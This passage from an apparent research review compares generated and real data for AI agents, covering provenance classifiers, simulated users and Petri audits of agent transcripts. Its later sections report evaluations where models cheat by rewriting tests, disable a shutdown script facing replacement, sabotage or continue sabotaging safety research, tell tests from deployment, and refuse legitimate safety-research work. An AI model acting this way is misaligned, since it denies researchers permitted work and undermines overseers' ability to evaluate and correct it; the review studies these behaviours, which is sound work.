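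The results were weaker for part-of-speech tagging. Across 56 shifts among eight domains, the drops varied so little that predicting the average drop every time gave an error of only 1.06 points. The plain proxy A-distance had a larger error, 1.24 points, and the variant had a slightly smaller one, 0.89 points.

*Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 distance measures on three language tasks. The proxy A-distance correlated with the drop in performance at 0.48 for part-of-speech tagging, 0.43 for recognising names and 0.54 for sentiment. The paper calls this distance a reliable indicator, which seems generous. If these are ordinary linear correlations, it accounts for between 18% and 29% of the variation in the drop. For sentiment, a simple comparison of word frequencies did better, with a correlation of about 0.72.

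*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) reports the strongest correlation, in a study of digits and natural photographs. The rank correlation between shift and accuracy was about −0.91, so larger shifts almost always came with lower accuracy. The study measured shift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of two sets of features, and did not use a provenance classifier. The features came from the task model, as in the better variant of Elsahar and Gallé's method.

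*UDALM* (2021), by contrast, found no correlation between proxy A-distance and performance on the new domain. It compared four ways of adapting BERT, a 2018 language model, to a new domain and averaged the results over 12 pairs of domains. The method with the lowest error on the new domains did not significantly reduce the distance compared with no adaptation. Training the model to make the domains indistinguishable did reduce the distance, but it weakened performance on the task. Error on the original domain did correlate with error on the new one.

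### Why the correlation holds in some studies and fails in others

A provenance classifier uses any feature that separates the two sets, including those that the task model ignores. Elsahar and Gallé tested this by adding a tag to the start of every review that marked it as source or target. The tag has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it makes the two sets very easy to separate, so the proxy A-distance reached its maximum for all 506 shifts. Because it had the same value everywhere, it couldn't predict anything, and its error was 4.35 points, the same as guessing the average drop.

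Using the task model's internal representation didn't help much, leaving an error of 4.6 points. In deeper models, this representation was less sensitive to the tag, probably because the later layers had learned to discard it. The best predictor under these conditions was the fall in the task model's own confidence, with an error of 2.8 points. The internal representation may help even less for agents, because a general-purpose language model has no single narrow task that would teach it to discard details like the tag.

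The number and variety of domains matter too. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, which are not independent because each domain appears in 14 of them. Elsahar and Gallé also found that the relation between distance and performance drop depended on the source domain, so a line fitted to one model's drops may be wrong for another model. The domains may also be less distinct than their names suggest. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found that, for most measures and tasks, texts from one dataset were not closer to each other than to texts from other datasets, and many would have fitted just as well in a neighbouring dataset.

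UDALM found no correlation, but it compared training methods on the same data, while the other studies kept the training method the same and changed the data. A representation that hides the differences between domains may also hide information the task needs. A developer who picks the model or prompt with the lowest separability is making the same kind of comparison as UDALM, so the other studies' positive results don't support that choice.

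Finally, the mix of correct answers can change. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assume only that the same input keeps the same answer, and they name differences in label distribution as a possible confounder. Suppose that an agent wrongly refuses 5% of harmless tasks and wrongly carries out 20% of dangerous ones. Its error rate is 12.5% in a training pool where half of the tasks are dangerous, but 5.2% in deployment, where 1% are dangerous. If the two sets differ in nothing else, the total variation distance between them is 0.49. Swapping the sets leaves this distance unchanged but more than doubles the error rate, so the distance alone cannot show whether performance will improve or worsen.

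### Using the scores to repair training

The data scientists who took up adversarial validation wanted better models more than a measurement. If the provenance classifier's scores reflect the differences that hurt, then a model that takes them into account should do better on the new data. Pan and colleagues, at Uber, tried three ways of doing this:

1. Feature selection removes the input columns on which the provenance classifier relies most, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until its AUC falls below a threshold. The task model then trains on the remaining columns.
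2. Validation selection picks the training examples that look most like the test set and uses them to decide when to stop training.
3. Inverse propensity weighting gives each training example a weight of c/(1 − c), where c is the probability that it comes from the test set.

The experiments used seven public datasets from a 2018 competition. On one of them the provenance classifier had an AUC of 49%, and none of the methods made any real difference. On the other six it had an AUC of 98% to 100%. Validation selection and weighting both did worse than no correction on all six, while feature selection with decision trees or random forests as the provenance classifier did better. On the largest dataset, the task model's test AUC was 81.9% without correction, 84.0% after feature selection with random forests and 79.7% with weighting.

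The choice of classifier mattered, though. With boosted trees, feature selection lowered the test AUC on one dataset from 64.1% to 52.4%. But boosted trees did best on Uber's own data, which the company uses to find riders who may take up a new product. The authors think this is because boosted trees handle missing values better, and 28% of Uber's values are missing.

Pan and colleagues suggest that weighting failed because the classifier's probabilities are noisy. Density ratios are least reliable when the classifier is nearly perfect, as it was here, so a few examples can dominate training. Trimming the largest weights was not enough on the public data.

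The Uber data also show that a perfect classifier score indicates little about the size of the loss. The provenance classifier separated the training data from the first test set with an AUC of 100%. The uncorrected task model had an AUC of 65.3% on validation data from the training period and 61.7% on that test set, a loss of 3.5 points. Feature selection with boosted trees removed 28 of the 309 columns and raised the test AUC to 64.8%, but it also raised the validation AUC to 69.3%, so validation overstated test performance by more than before.

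Qian and colleagues studied loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict defaults on about 247,000 loans from January 2018 to June 2019, and tested it on about 29,000 loans from the following 15 months. The provenance classifier had an AUC of 0.968. Their results were:

| How the study used the classifier's scores | AUC on later loans |
|---|---|
| Not at all (ordinary cross-validation on all loans) | 0.7237 |
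| As weights on the training loans | 0.7202 |
| To drop the loans least like the test set | 0.7315 |
| To choose validation loans, while training on all loans | 0.7327 |

Weighting did not help here either. Choosing validation data helped, unlike at Uber, but it raised the AUC by only 0.009. Each of the last two rows reports the best of 20 cut-offs, chosen by the AUC on the test loans themselves, so part of the gain may be luck. In the run with weights, the validation AUC was 0.7149, slightly lower than the test AUC. The model ranked borrowers as well in the later period as in the earlier one, even though the two periods were almost perfectly separable.

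### Testing for a difference that hurts

A two-sample test checks for any difference, so a researcher has to bring in the task to find out whether a difference does harm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the new examples that the provenance classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking how often the task model gets them right. If the model does badly, the shift is probably harmful. They found that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total number of examples, though they admit that having someone who can supply correct labels is a strong assumption. If only a small part of the new data differs, the check will probably overstate the overall loss, because it uses the examples that differ most.

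Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test without new labels for harmful shifts, which they define as those that may weaken a model's ability to generalise. They train more models of the same kind as the original on the same labelled data, adding a small reward for disagreeing with the original on the new, unlabelled examples. The reward is so small that disagreeing on every new example is worth less than one more correct answer on the training data.

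If the training data determine the answers for the new examples, the models can hardly disagree on them without making mistakes on the training data. The original model's answers on the new examples are little better than guesses when the models can disagree freely. To find out how much disagreement is normal, Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh examples from the original distribution. The test flags a shift if disagreement on the new examples is above the 95th percentile of these runs.

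They tested this on three shifts that lower accuracy: a new version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart-disease records from different countries. The table compares the classifier two-sample test with the version of their test that did best overall, which uses the entropy of the models' combined predictions instead of how often the models disagree.

| Shift | Two-sample test, 10 examples | Disagreement test, 10 examples | Two-sample test, 50 examples | Disagreement test, 50 examples |
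|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of CIFAR-10 | 3% | 35% | 4% | 92% |
| Slides from other hospitals | 11% | 97% | 59% | 100% |
| Heart records from other countries | 15% | 45% | 98% | 100% |

On the new version of CIFAR-10, the two-sample test raised an alarm no more often than it would with identical sets, although the shift lowers accuracy. The reverse happened on COIL-100, where the detectors found a clear difference that did no harm. All three shifts in the comparison were harmful, so it measures how quickly each test catches a harmful shift, but not how often it raises no alarm on a harmless one. Like the two-sample test, the disagreement test can't detect concept shift.

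### What these tests need and agents often lack

Each way of measuring harm requires something that a two-sample test does not:

| Method | What it needs besides examples from both sets | The difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the drop from the distance (Elsahar and Gallé) | Labelled test sets from several other domains | Few developers have graded transcripts from several kinds of deployment |
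| Labelling the most foreign examples (Rabanser and colleagues) | A reliable source of correct labels for some new examples | Graders have to judge whole transcripts, and serious failures are rare |
| Training models to disagree (Ginsberg and colleagues) | The labelled training data, and the means to retrain the model many times | Retraining is expensive, and agents don't choose from a fixed list of answers |

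Labels are the most common obstacle. An agent's run is harder to label than a photograph because the grader has to judge dozens of actions and may need facts that aren't in the transcript. If an agent acts unsafely in one run out of 1,000, a developer has to grade about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe run. A sample large enough to measure ordinary accuracy therefore gives very little information about how often such an agent acts unsafely.

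The disagreement test needs no new labels, but it needs access to the model itself, so people who can only use an agent through a company's interface can't run it. It can take 505 rounds of training, with up to five for each of the 100 calibration runs and five more for the new examples. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that each round can be short because it starts from the model in use, and that a developer can do the calibration before deployment. It's also unclear what counts as disagreement between agents, since two agents may call different tools in a different order and both do the job safely. A developer could compare only whether each run ends in an unsafe action, but that again requires a grader.

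Rabanser and colleagues' check is the easiest to adapt because it doesn't require training the agent. A developer could use a provenance classifier to find the logged tasks least like the generated ones, run the agent on them, and have people grade the results. The experiment with the tags is a reason for caution here too. If the logged tasks stand out because of a date format, the check will select tasks with that format, and the grades may not reflect any of the differences that matter.

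Another option is to measure the loss directly on a shift that the developer creates. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) train fault detectors for power grids and building equipment. A random split puts every known type of fault in both the training and the validation data, so validation does not test how a detector handles a new type. The researchers instead hold out one type at a time, train on the rest and validate on the held-out type. They report that choosing models this way substantially improved detection of unseen faults in all three systems they studied.

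A developer of safety scenarios could do the same with types of risk, for example by training an agent without any scenarios that hide instructions in tool descriptions and then testing it on those. The generator already supplies the labels, so the developer would only need to do the additional training runs. But the held-out scenarios still come from the same generator, so this would test the shift to new types of risk, not the shift from generated to real scenarios.

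## Generated tasks, tools and users compared with human ones

Researchers need human-made material to study how generated scenarios differ from real ones. They have mostly compared one part of a scenario at a time: the task, the tools or the user. The evidence is weakest for tool environments and strongest for simulated users, where hundreds of people have done the same tasks as the simulators.

### Rating realism and guessing the source

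Developers often check generated scenarios by rating how realistic they are. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios to study when agents scheme, or covertly pursue goals at odds with what people want from them. The language model Qwen3-32B rated 200 of these scenarios on 14 criteria, from 1 (unrealistic) to 4 (highly realistic), and the average was 3.21. People who rated 40 scenarios found the settings and the agents' roles convincing (3.83 and 3.88), but gave lower scores for whether the agent could complete the task (2.70) and whether the tools suited it (2.93).

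In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated more than 6,000 computer-use tasks by chaining simple steps into longer jobs. Annotators reviewed 100 of them, asking "Could a real human user plausibly complete this task using standard software tools?", and answered yes for 91%.

Neither study put human-written tasks through the same check, so it's hard to say whether 3.21 or 91% is good. Real requests might well score lower, since people leave things out and ask for things the software can't do. In SchemeArena, Qwen3-32B was also one of the three models that wrote the scenarios, so it was partly judging its own output. Ruan and colleagues then kept a scenario only if Qwen3-32B judged that at least one agent had schemed in it. The 400 scenarios are therefore a sample of situations that provoke scheming, not of ordinary use, however plausible each one looks.

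In a provenance test, the judge guesses whether a scenario is generated or real. A scenario can pass a realism rating because real users could produce it, yet fail this test because the generator produces others like it much more often than they do. The generated request to the email assistant, two polite sentences with a file name and a full address, would pass a realism rating, since anyone might write it. But if 60% of generated requests and only 3% of real ones look like this, and there are equal numbers of both, the probability that the request is generated is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.03), or 95%.

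Some differences appear only across the whole set. For safety and privacy, Xie and colleagues told their generator to avoid any task that involves login credentials or sending email. No single task looks odd for lacking a login, so the annotators had no reason to mark one down for it. But a set without logins or email is a poor sample of what people do on computers, and a classifier could use a login as conclusive evidence that a task is real.

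Generated tasks can be correct individually and still differ as a set from existing ones. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), human reviewers judged 97.8% of generated tasks correct but rated nearly 70% of them unlike established benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of tasks from those benchmarks. With equal numbers of each, guessing "generated" when a reviewer called a task unlike the benchmarks, and "benchmark" otherwise, would be right about 80% of the time. This puts the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets at about 0.6 or more. The tasks were general ones such as maths and code, and the reference was a set of benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how far either set is from real use.

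*NexForge* (2026) generates command-line tasks for training agents and compares versions of its pipeline. The version with the lowest quality per task, mainly because its tasks came with fewer files to work on, still led to better results on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 than a version without the profile that sets the mix of task types. The paper attributes the gap to the shape of the task distribution. This is only one comparison between two weakened versions, but it suggests that checking tasks one by one can miss what matters most for training.

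### Synthetic and natural bugs

Software engineering is the easiest field in which to test whether generated tasks can be told apart from real ones, because public code repositories contain many bugs that nobody made on purpose. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), researchers collected 200 real bugs from GitHub issues and 200 synthetic ones, and asked 11 people with Python experience to label them as real or synthetic. The participants gave 377 labels, about 34 each, and 55.17% were correct.

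The participants labelled 64.8% of the real bugs as real, but also 54.9% of the synthetic ones, so they leaned towards "real". The difference of 9.9 points gives a minimum TV of 0.10. If the labels were independent, guessing would produce an accuracy above 54.2% in only one study in twenty, so the participants did slightly better than chance. The labels probably aren't fully independent, because 11 people supplied all of them.

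*SWE-Synth* concludes that people find its bugs hard to tell from real ones, and its results support that. But they don't establish that the bugs are close to real ones in distribution, because a person who sees a few dozen bugs is a weak classifier.

Synthetic bugs are attractive because they take little human effort to produce. For the Python project Flask, *SWE-smith* (2025) estimates that collecting one natural task takes about 207 minutes of human effort, compared with 10.6 seconds for one of its synthetic tasks. But it does not recommend its tasks for evaluation, partly because they have no hidden tests and partly because their faithfulness to real issues would first need thorough analysis.

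Later work has tried to generate bugs in a more natural way. *BugPilot* (2025) has an agent add a feature to a codebase and keeps the cases in which it accidentally breaks existing tests. A model fine-tuned on 1,200 runs with these accidental bugs did 2% better than one trained on twice as many runs with deliberate bugs. The accidental bugs also had a more natural mix of categories. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes to produce similar bugs in new code. BugPilot's result fits the idea that tasks closer to real work make better training data, but both sets of bugs were generated, and the accidental ones may have helped for another reason, such as being harder.

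None of these studies trained a classifier on generated and human-written tasks. Two searches of arXiv covered work from 2025 onwards, one for classifiers that separate generated from human-written agent tasks and one for comparisons of synthetic with natural bugs. Neither found a study that applies a provenance classifier to a generated safety training pool. Such a study may exist, because neither search named these pools explicitly or covered the wider web or forums. Kissane and colleagues ran a provenance test on transcripts of automated audits, which are used to test agents rather than train them.

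### The tool environment

A scenario's tools can be real while the data behind them is generated. In SchemeArena, the generator chose from 1,334 tools listed on RapidAPI, a marketplace for software interfaces, and wrote the initial files, such as source code and logs. Ruan and colleagues asked their human raters to check tools and workflows against outside references where necessary. The low marks for solvability and tool appropriateness therefore mean that the generator often matched real tools poorly to tasks. These ratings come from only 40 scenarios, and they don't measure whether the tools return realistic results. Replaying a recorded session with simulated tools tests that more directly, because the real result of each call is known.

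*Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline, which the scenario ratings lack, for the kind of records a database tool might return. The researchers combined a statistical model with a language model to generate linked tables, such as hospital admissions and household spending. A judge model, Qwen3 8B, saw several similar real records and then rated another record's realism from 1 to 5. Generated records scored 3.8, while real records that the researchers had held back scored 4.7. Without the score for real records, a reader might think 3.8 was good or take 5 as the target.

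A baseline also turns a realism rating into a measure of distance. The difference in an agent's unsafe rate is at most TV, and the same limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1. A scale from 1 to 5 is four times as wide, so a gap of 0.9 in average rating means that TV is at least 0.9/4, or about 0.22. Qwen3 8B had also generated the records it rated, so its ratings of them may be too high. Ruan and colleagues could compute the same minimum for SchemeArena if their judge also rated real agent tasks on the same scale.

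### Simulated customers and human ones

Many agent tests use a language model to play the user. Two studies from 2026 replaced that model with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer has written instructions. A task succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and, for some tasks, the agent has also passed on the required information.

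In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three separate groups, 451 people in total, do the same 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 user simulators. They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100: communication style, how the user shares information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and the ratings users give afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, and the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

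The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues call the simulators an "easy mode" for the agent because they gave complete information at once and rarely got annoyed. With four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users, the agent did worse than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

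Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the retail tasks and recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. The table shows how often users' messages had each feature in both studies. The last column gives the difference between the two rates, which is the minimum TV between single messages.

| Share of user messages that | Study | Simulated | People | Minimum TV |
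|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain polite phrases | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 49.0% | 15.3% | 0.34 |
| contain polite phrases | Seshadri and colleagues | 39.2% | 19.9% | 0.19 |
| are short | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 1.0% | 29.0% | 0.28 |
| switch to another approach | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 19.1% | 8.4% | 0.11 |
| contain a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 18.8% | 9.8% | 0.09 |
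| express uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 14.6% | 7.3% | 0.07 |

A classifier that checked only for polite phrases would identify the source of a single GPT-4o message 67% of the time, and a whole conversation would give it several messages to use. These rates are approximate because they come from word lists and pattern matching. Zhou and colleagues' index compares average rates, not individual conversations, so a simulator could match every average even if all its customers behaved like the same average person.

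Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human users wrote similar numbers of words per message, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the simulator wrote far fewer short messages than people did. Both can be true if people mix very short messages with long ones, and a classifier could use that difference in spread even where the average lengths are similar.

Seshadri and colleagues also show that similar average success rates can hide larger differences at individual difficulty levels. They defined six levels by the agent's success rate with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%, and chose three tasks from each. The average with simulated users was therefore 50% by design, and with American participants it was 45.2%. But across the difficulty levels, the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where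 it always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had a 60% success rate in simulation.

Some of this gap probably comes from how they chose the tasks. They sorted them by the results of five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Repeating the simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the 30.8% comes from this. The sorting explains less of the drop on the tasks with 60% success, where luck could have made the simulated success rate either too high or too low.

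Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but for only 24.5% of those with people, where the user was more often at fault. An agent trained on the simulated failures would get much practice at avoiding its own mistakes but little at recovering from a customer's misunderstanding.

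The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This 11.2-point difference is larger than the overall gap between simulated and human customers, so any distance between simulated and human users also depends on who is in the reference sample. In both studies, participants were paid to act out written instructions and were not resolving problems of their own. Zhou and colleagues' participants also judged that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark counted as failures had succeeded, so the success rates in both studies depend on a strict automatic check.

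Making simulators more human is harder than removing their obvious quirks. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human rates, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate matched the human one less closely. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with a prompt that limited politeness, which reduced the gaps for the groups the simulator had represented worst.

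### AI-text detectors on user messages

An AI-text detector is a ready-made provenance classifier. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector called Pangram on the opening messages of simulated users. They tested 2,000 messages from each simulator, each between 50 and 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pangram estimates the likelihood that a person wrote each message, and the researchers averaged these estimates. They compared assistant models prompted to act as users with their own UserLM-8b, a small model they trained on 343,951 real conversations to write the user's side. The human messages came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

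| Who wrote the opening message | Average likelihood of a human author | Minimum TV from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | – |
| UserLM-8b | 80.2% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user | 3.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a user | 0.04% | 0.90 |

The last column is again the difference between the averages. The assistant models were prompted to avoid being verbose, spread information over several messages and make occasional typos, but this didn't help. A classifier could therefore distinguish a training pool in which GPT-4o plays the user from real use almost perfectly by the opening messages alone, at least for messages of this length.

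UserLM-8b's score is much weaker evidence, because Pangram is a general detector that wasn't trained to recognise UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues suggest that such detectors mainly recognise the style of assistants. A classifier trained on UserLM-8b's messages might easily separate them from human ones.

Zhou and colleagues' results show how much the detector misses. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, lower than most of the prompted assistants they report. It used 4.8 names, order numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It was trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, which may explain why it wrote like a person but simulated customers poorly.

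Naous and colleagues also had GPT-4o solve 65 maths and programming problems in conversation with each simulator. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But the experiment had no human users, and UserLM-8b changed the problems as well as how they were asked. It covered less of the required information than the other simulators and often added requirements that weren't in the original problem, such as a function name. The experiment shows that the score depends heavily on which model plays the user, but not which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users.

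A simulated user can follow its instructions without sounding human. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on τ-bench tasks by whether they carry out the role the benchmark gives them, and states that it does not measure human realism. A simulator could score perfectly and still be unrealistically polite in every message. A more realistic one might forget many of its instructions, as people do, which makes it hard for developers to tell whether the agent or the user caused a failure.

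### Synthetic call-centre dialogues

The most detailed comparison of whole conversations is *Mirage* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2026; an earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet*), from the call-centre analytics company Observe.AI. The researchers used five methods to generate call transcripts in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French from a real call's summary, sequence of topics and quality-assessment form. A judge model labelled every message and every call on 17 metrics, and the researchers compared how often each label occurred in real and generated calls. Two annotators with linguistics training checked 972 labels and agreed substantially with the judge on all metrics.

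| Label | Real calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional disfluency (one type of break in fluent speech) | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Positive sentiment in a message | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Formal language in a message | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Smooth flow across the whole call | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

The human call-centre agents were also less helpful than the generated ones. About 40% of their messages offered no solution, while most generated messages offered one or explained a procedure. These results show what the differences are, which a single AUC or an average similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) does not. But the researchers chose the 17 metrics in advance, so a trained classifier might find a difference they don't cover. The disfluencies and transcription errors come from speech, so they matter little for agents that work with typed text.

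Devanathan and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that generated and real calls match on a metric, but a small sample can also produce a high p-value. For one method in English, the types of question differed significantly (p < 0.001), although the divergence between the two distributions was only 0.003, where 0 means identical. The course of the customer's emotions over a call did not differ significantly (p = 0.381), although its divergence was 0.162. The researchers tested 50 calls per language, and each call contains many messages but only one emotional course. The small sample of emotional courses makes a difference hard to confirm and also tends to inflate the divergence, so the customers' emotions may or may not match.

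The researchers also tested whether the difference does harm in practice. They had language models answer yes-or-no questions about a call, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's name. An optimiser improved the prompt with labelled examples from either real or generated calls, and the researchers scored the resulting prompts on 4,184 questions from 756 other calls. Macro F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, averaged 0.664 across four language models with real examples and 0.598 with the best of the generated ones. The gap was larger in the other languages than in English.

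This comes closer to what a developer of training scenarios wants to know than any provenance score does, because it measures the loss directly. But the task was to grade conversations, not to act in them, and the design doesn't allow the loss to be attributed to any of the 17 metrics. Wrong labels may also have contributed to the loss. The real and generated examples had the same questions and answers and differed only in the transcript, but the generated English calls matched their quality-assessment forms imperfectly, scoring 0.80 to 0.88 out of 1. If the form records that the agent verified the customer's name and the generated call skips that step, the example teaches the wrong answer, however natural the dialogue sounds.

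## Simulated audits compared in pairs with deployment transcripts

The comparisons of tasks, users and phone calls leave out most of an agent's work, which is calling tools and acting on the results. Automated audits produce complete agent transcripts, so researchers can pair one with the transcript of a real session and ask a judge which is real. Three studies from 2026 did this with Anthropic's Petri.

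### How a Petri audit works

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text that tells an auditor model what to test. One seed by Kissane and colleagues specifies a coding assistant and a codebase with a real bug in the part that writes HTML tables. The user wants the assistant to make a failing test pass without changing the tests, but the test includes a condition no fix can satisfy. The audit checks whether the assistant cheats by rewriting the test.

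The auditor simulates everything that the model under test, the target, interacts with. It writes the target's system prompt, defines its tools and sends the user's messages. When the target opens a file or runs the tests, the auditor makes up the contents or the output. It has to keep all of this consistent over dozens of calls. Afterwards a separate judge model scores the transcript for misconduct.

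The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else, often because the target refused or said it suspected a test, so one audit can have several branches. Kissane and colleagues compared only the last branch with real sessions, because the auditor has usually tried hardest there. This tends to leave out attempts that the target recognized as tests.

### The realism win rate

To compute the realism win rate of an audit, researchers have the judge compare the audit's transcript with each transcript in the reference sample, one at a time. If the judge picks the audit as the real one over 8 of 25 real transcripts, the audit's win rate is 32%. The researchers then average the win rates of all the audits. An average of about 50% means that the judge can't tell simulated audits from real transcripts. Some studies report the judge's accuracy instead, and an accuracy of 62% corresponds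 to a win rate of 38%.

### Separating the task from the environment

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In their scenarios, the target model plays a research assistant inside Anthropic and is asked, for example, to generate training data that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed is the target itself. The target can sabotage the work by deliberately doing it badly.

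To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise each logged Claude Code session in their reference sample as a task, and then ran these tasks in their simulator. This gave them three sets of transcripts:

| Set | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Logged sessions | Ordinary | Real |
| Reruns of the logged tasks | Ordinary | Simulated |
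| Sabotage scenarios | High-stakes | Simulated |

The reruns and the logs involve roughly the same tasks, so a judge that can tell them apart is detecting differences in the environment. If it can't, but can still tell the sabotage scenarios from the logs, it is probably detecting differences in the task.

Souly and colleagues made their simulator more elaborate than plain Petri by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copying Claude Code's tools and the way it manages long conversations. On the ordinary tasks, most of the judge models did worse than chance at telling simulated transcripts from real ones. The best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.13 if the pairs were random. On the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged plain Petri more test-like than their simulator 74%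 of the time.

Even with the better simulator, every judge tended to pick the sabotage scenarios as the tests when comparing them with the logs. In their reasoning, they often noted that the scenarios were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions.

The comparison on ordinary tasks is imperfect. All the logged sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge compared them with simulated runs of its own. The judge with 62% accuracy could therefore have noticed differences between two agents' habits as well as between environments. The auditor also had to make up the user's messages, because a summary drops their exact wording.

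Souly and colleagues argue that differences in the task may matter less than differences in the environment. A model that becomes suspicious when asked to change its successor's values would presumably be just as suspicious if a real researcher asked, so its behaviour in the test would still be a guide to its behaviour in use. This depends on the environment being equally convincing in both cases, because a real session may contain details that settle the model's doubts.

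Two incidents at the institute give the argument some support. In the simulated scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request to format text that described the study's scenarios, and at first refused to help a researcher edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused the editing request too, even after reading a file that explained why the research mattered. These anecdotes don't measure how often such refusals happen, but they show that a behaviour found in easily recognised scenarios also occurred in ordinary work.

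Later in 2026, UK AISI tested four newer Claude models on an enlarged set of 297 scenarios in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and found no spontaneous sabotage. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from deployment data when asked to. UK AISI called this an important limitation, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

The same work includes a test that is not meant to resemble common use. Another model begins to sabotage a research task, and the target model has to continue from that history as if it were its own. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI acknowledges that models may never encounter this situation and treats the evidence as less direct. It still considers the test useful, partly because a model could inherit another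 model's unfinished work when several models share a research environment.

### Real prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues built on the pairwise comparison. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and codebases, with an index and tips on how to use them. They ran ten audits on each of five scenarios like the one with the HTML tables. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge, and the reference sample was 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions.

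The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The conversion from pairwise accuracy to distance turns these figures into the following:

| Auditor | Win rate | AUC | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Petri | 4.6% | 0.954 | 0.70 |
| With real prompts, tools and codebases | 32.8% | 0.672 | 0.19 |

Both distances are lower bounds, so the true distance may have fallen by less than the measured drop. They are also based on one programmer's sessions, so some of the distance may come from that programmer's habits and projects.

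Further experiments suggest that the gain came from the environment. Real system prompts and tools improved the win rate substantially even without the codebases. Codebases less relevant to the scenario were only slightly worse, although the auditor was then more likely to ignore the library and invent its own code. The library also helped on three harmless tasks, such as training a small classifier, where the request itself gives a judge little reason for suspicion.

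For audits that test whether a model flatters its users, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations and prompted it to use them as inspiration. The judge saw only the opening message, and the win rate hardly changed. An auditor can copy a real system prompt word for word, but it still has to write a new user message for each scenario.

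### When a real conversation looks like a test

The library also failed on a higher-stakes scenario, in which the target, this time Sonnet 4, learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has the chance to disable the shutdown script. The win rate was near 0% even with the library. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the seed so that the target first makes progress on a long research project, and the alert arrives at the end of an ordinary tool result. This raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

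These figures come from a different reference sample of 30 transcripts. Ten were Claude Code sessions, and twenty came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Ten of the WildChat conversations involved misuse or harmful requests, and the other ten involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare these real transcripts with each other. Harmful conversations had the lowest win rates, vulnerable ones the next lowest, and Claude Code sessions the highest. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore inclined to call a real conversation a test because of what the user wanted. This bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, was the judge.

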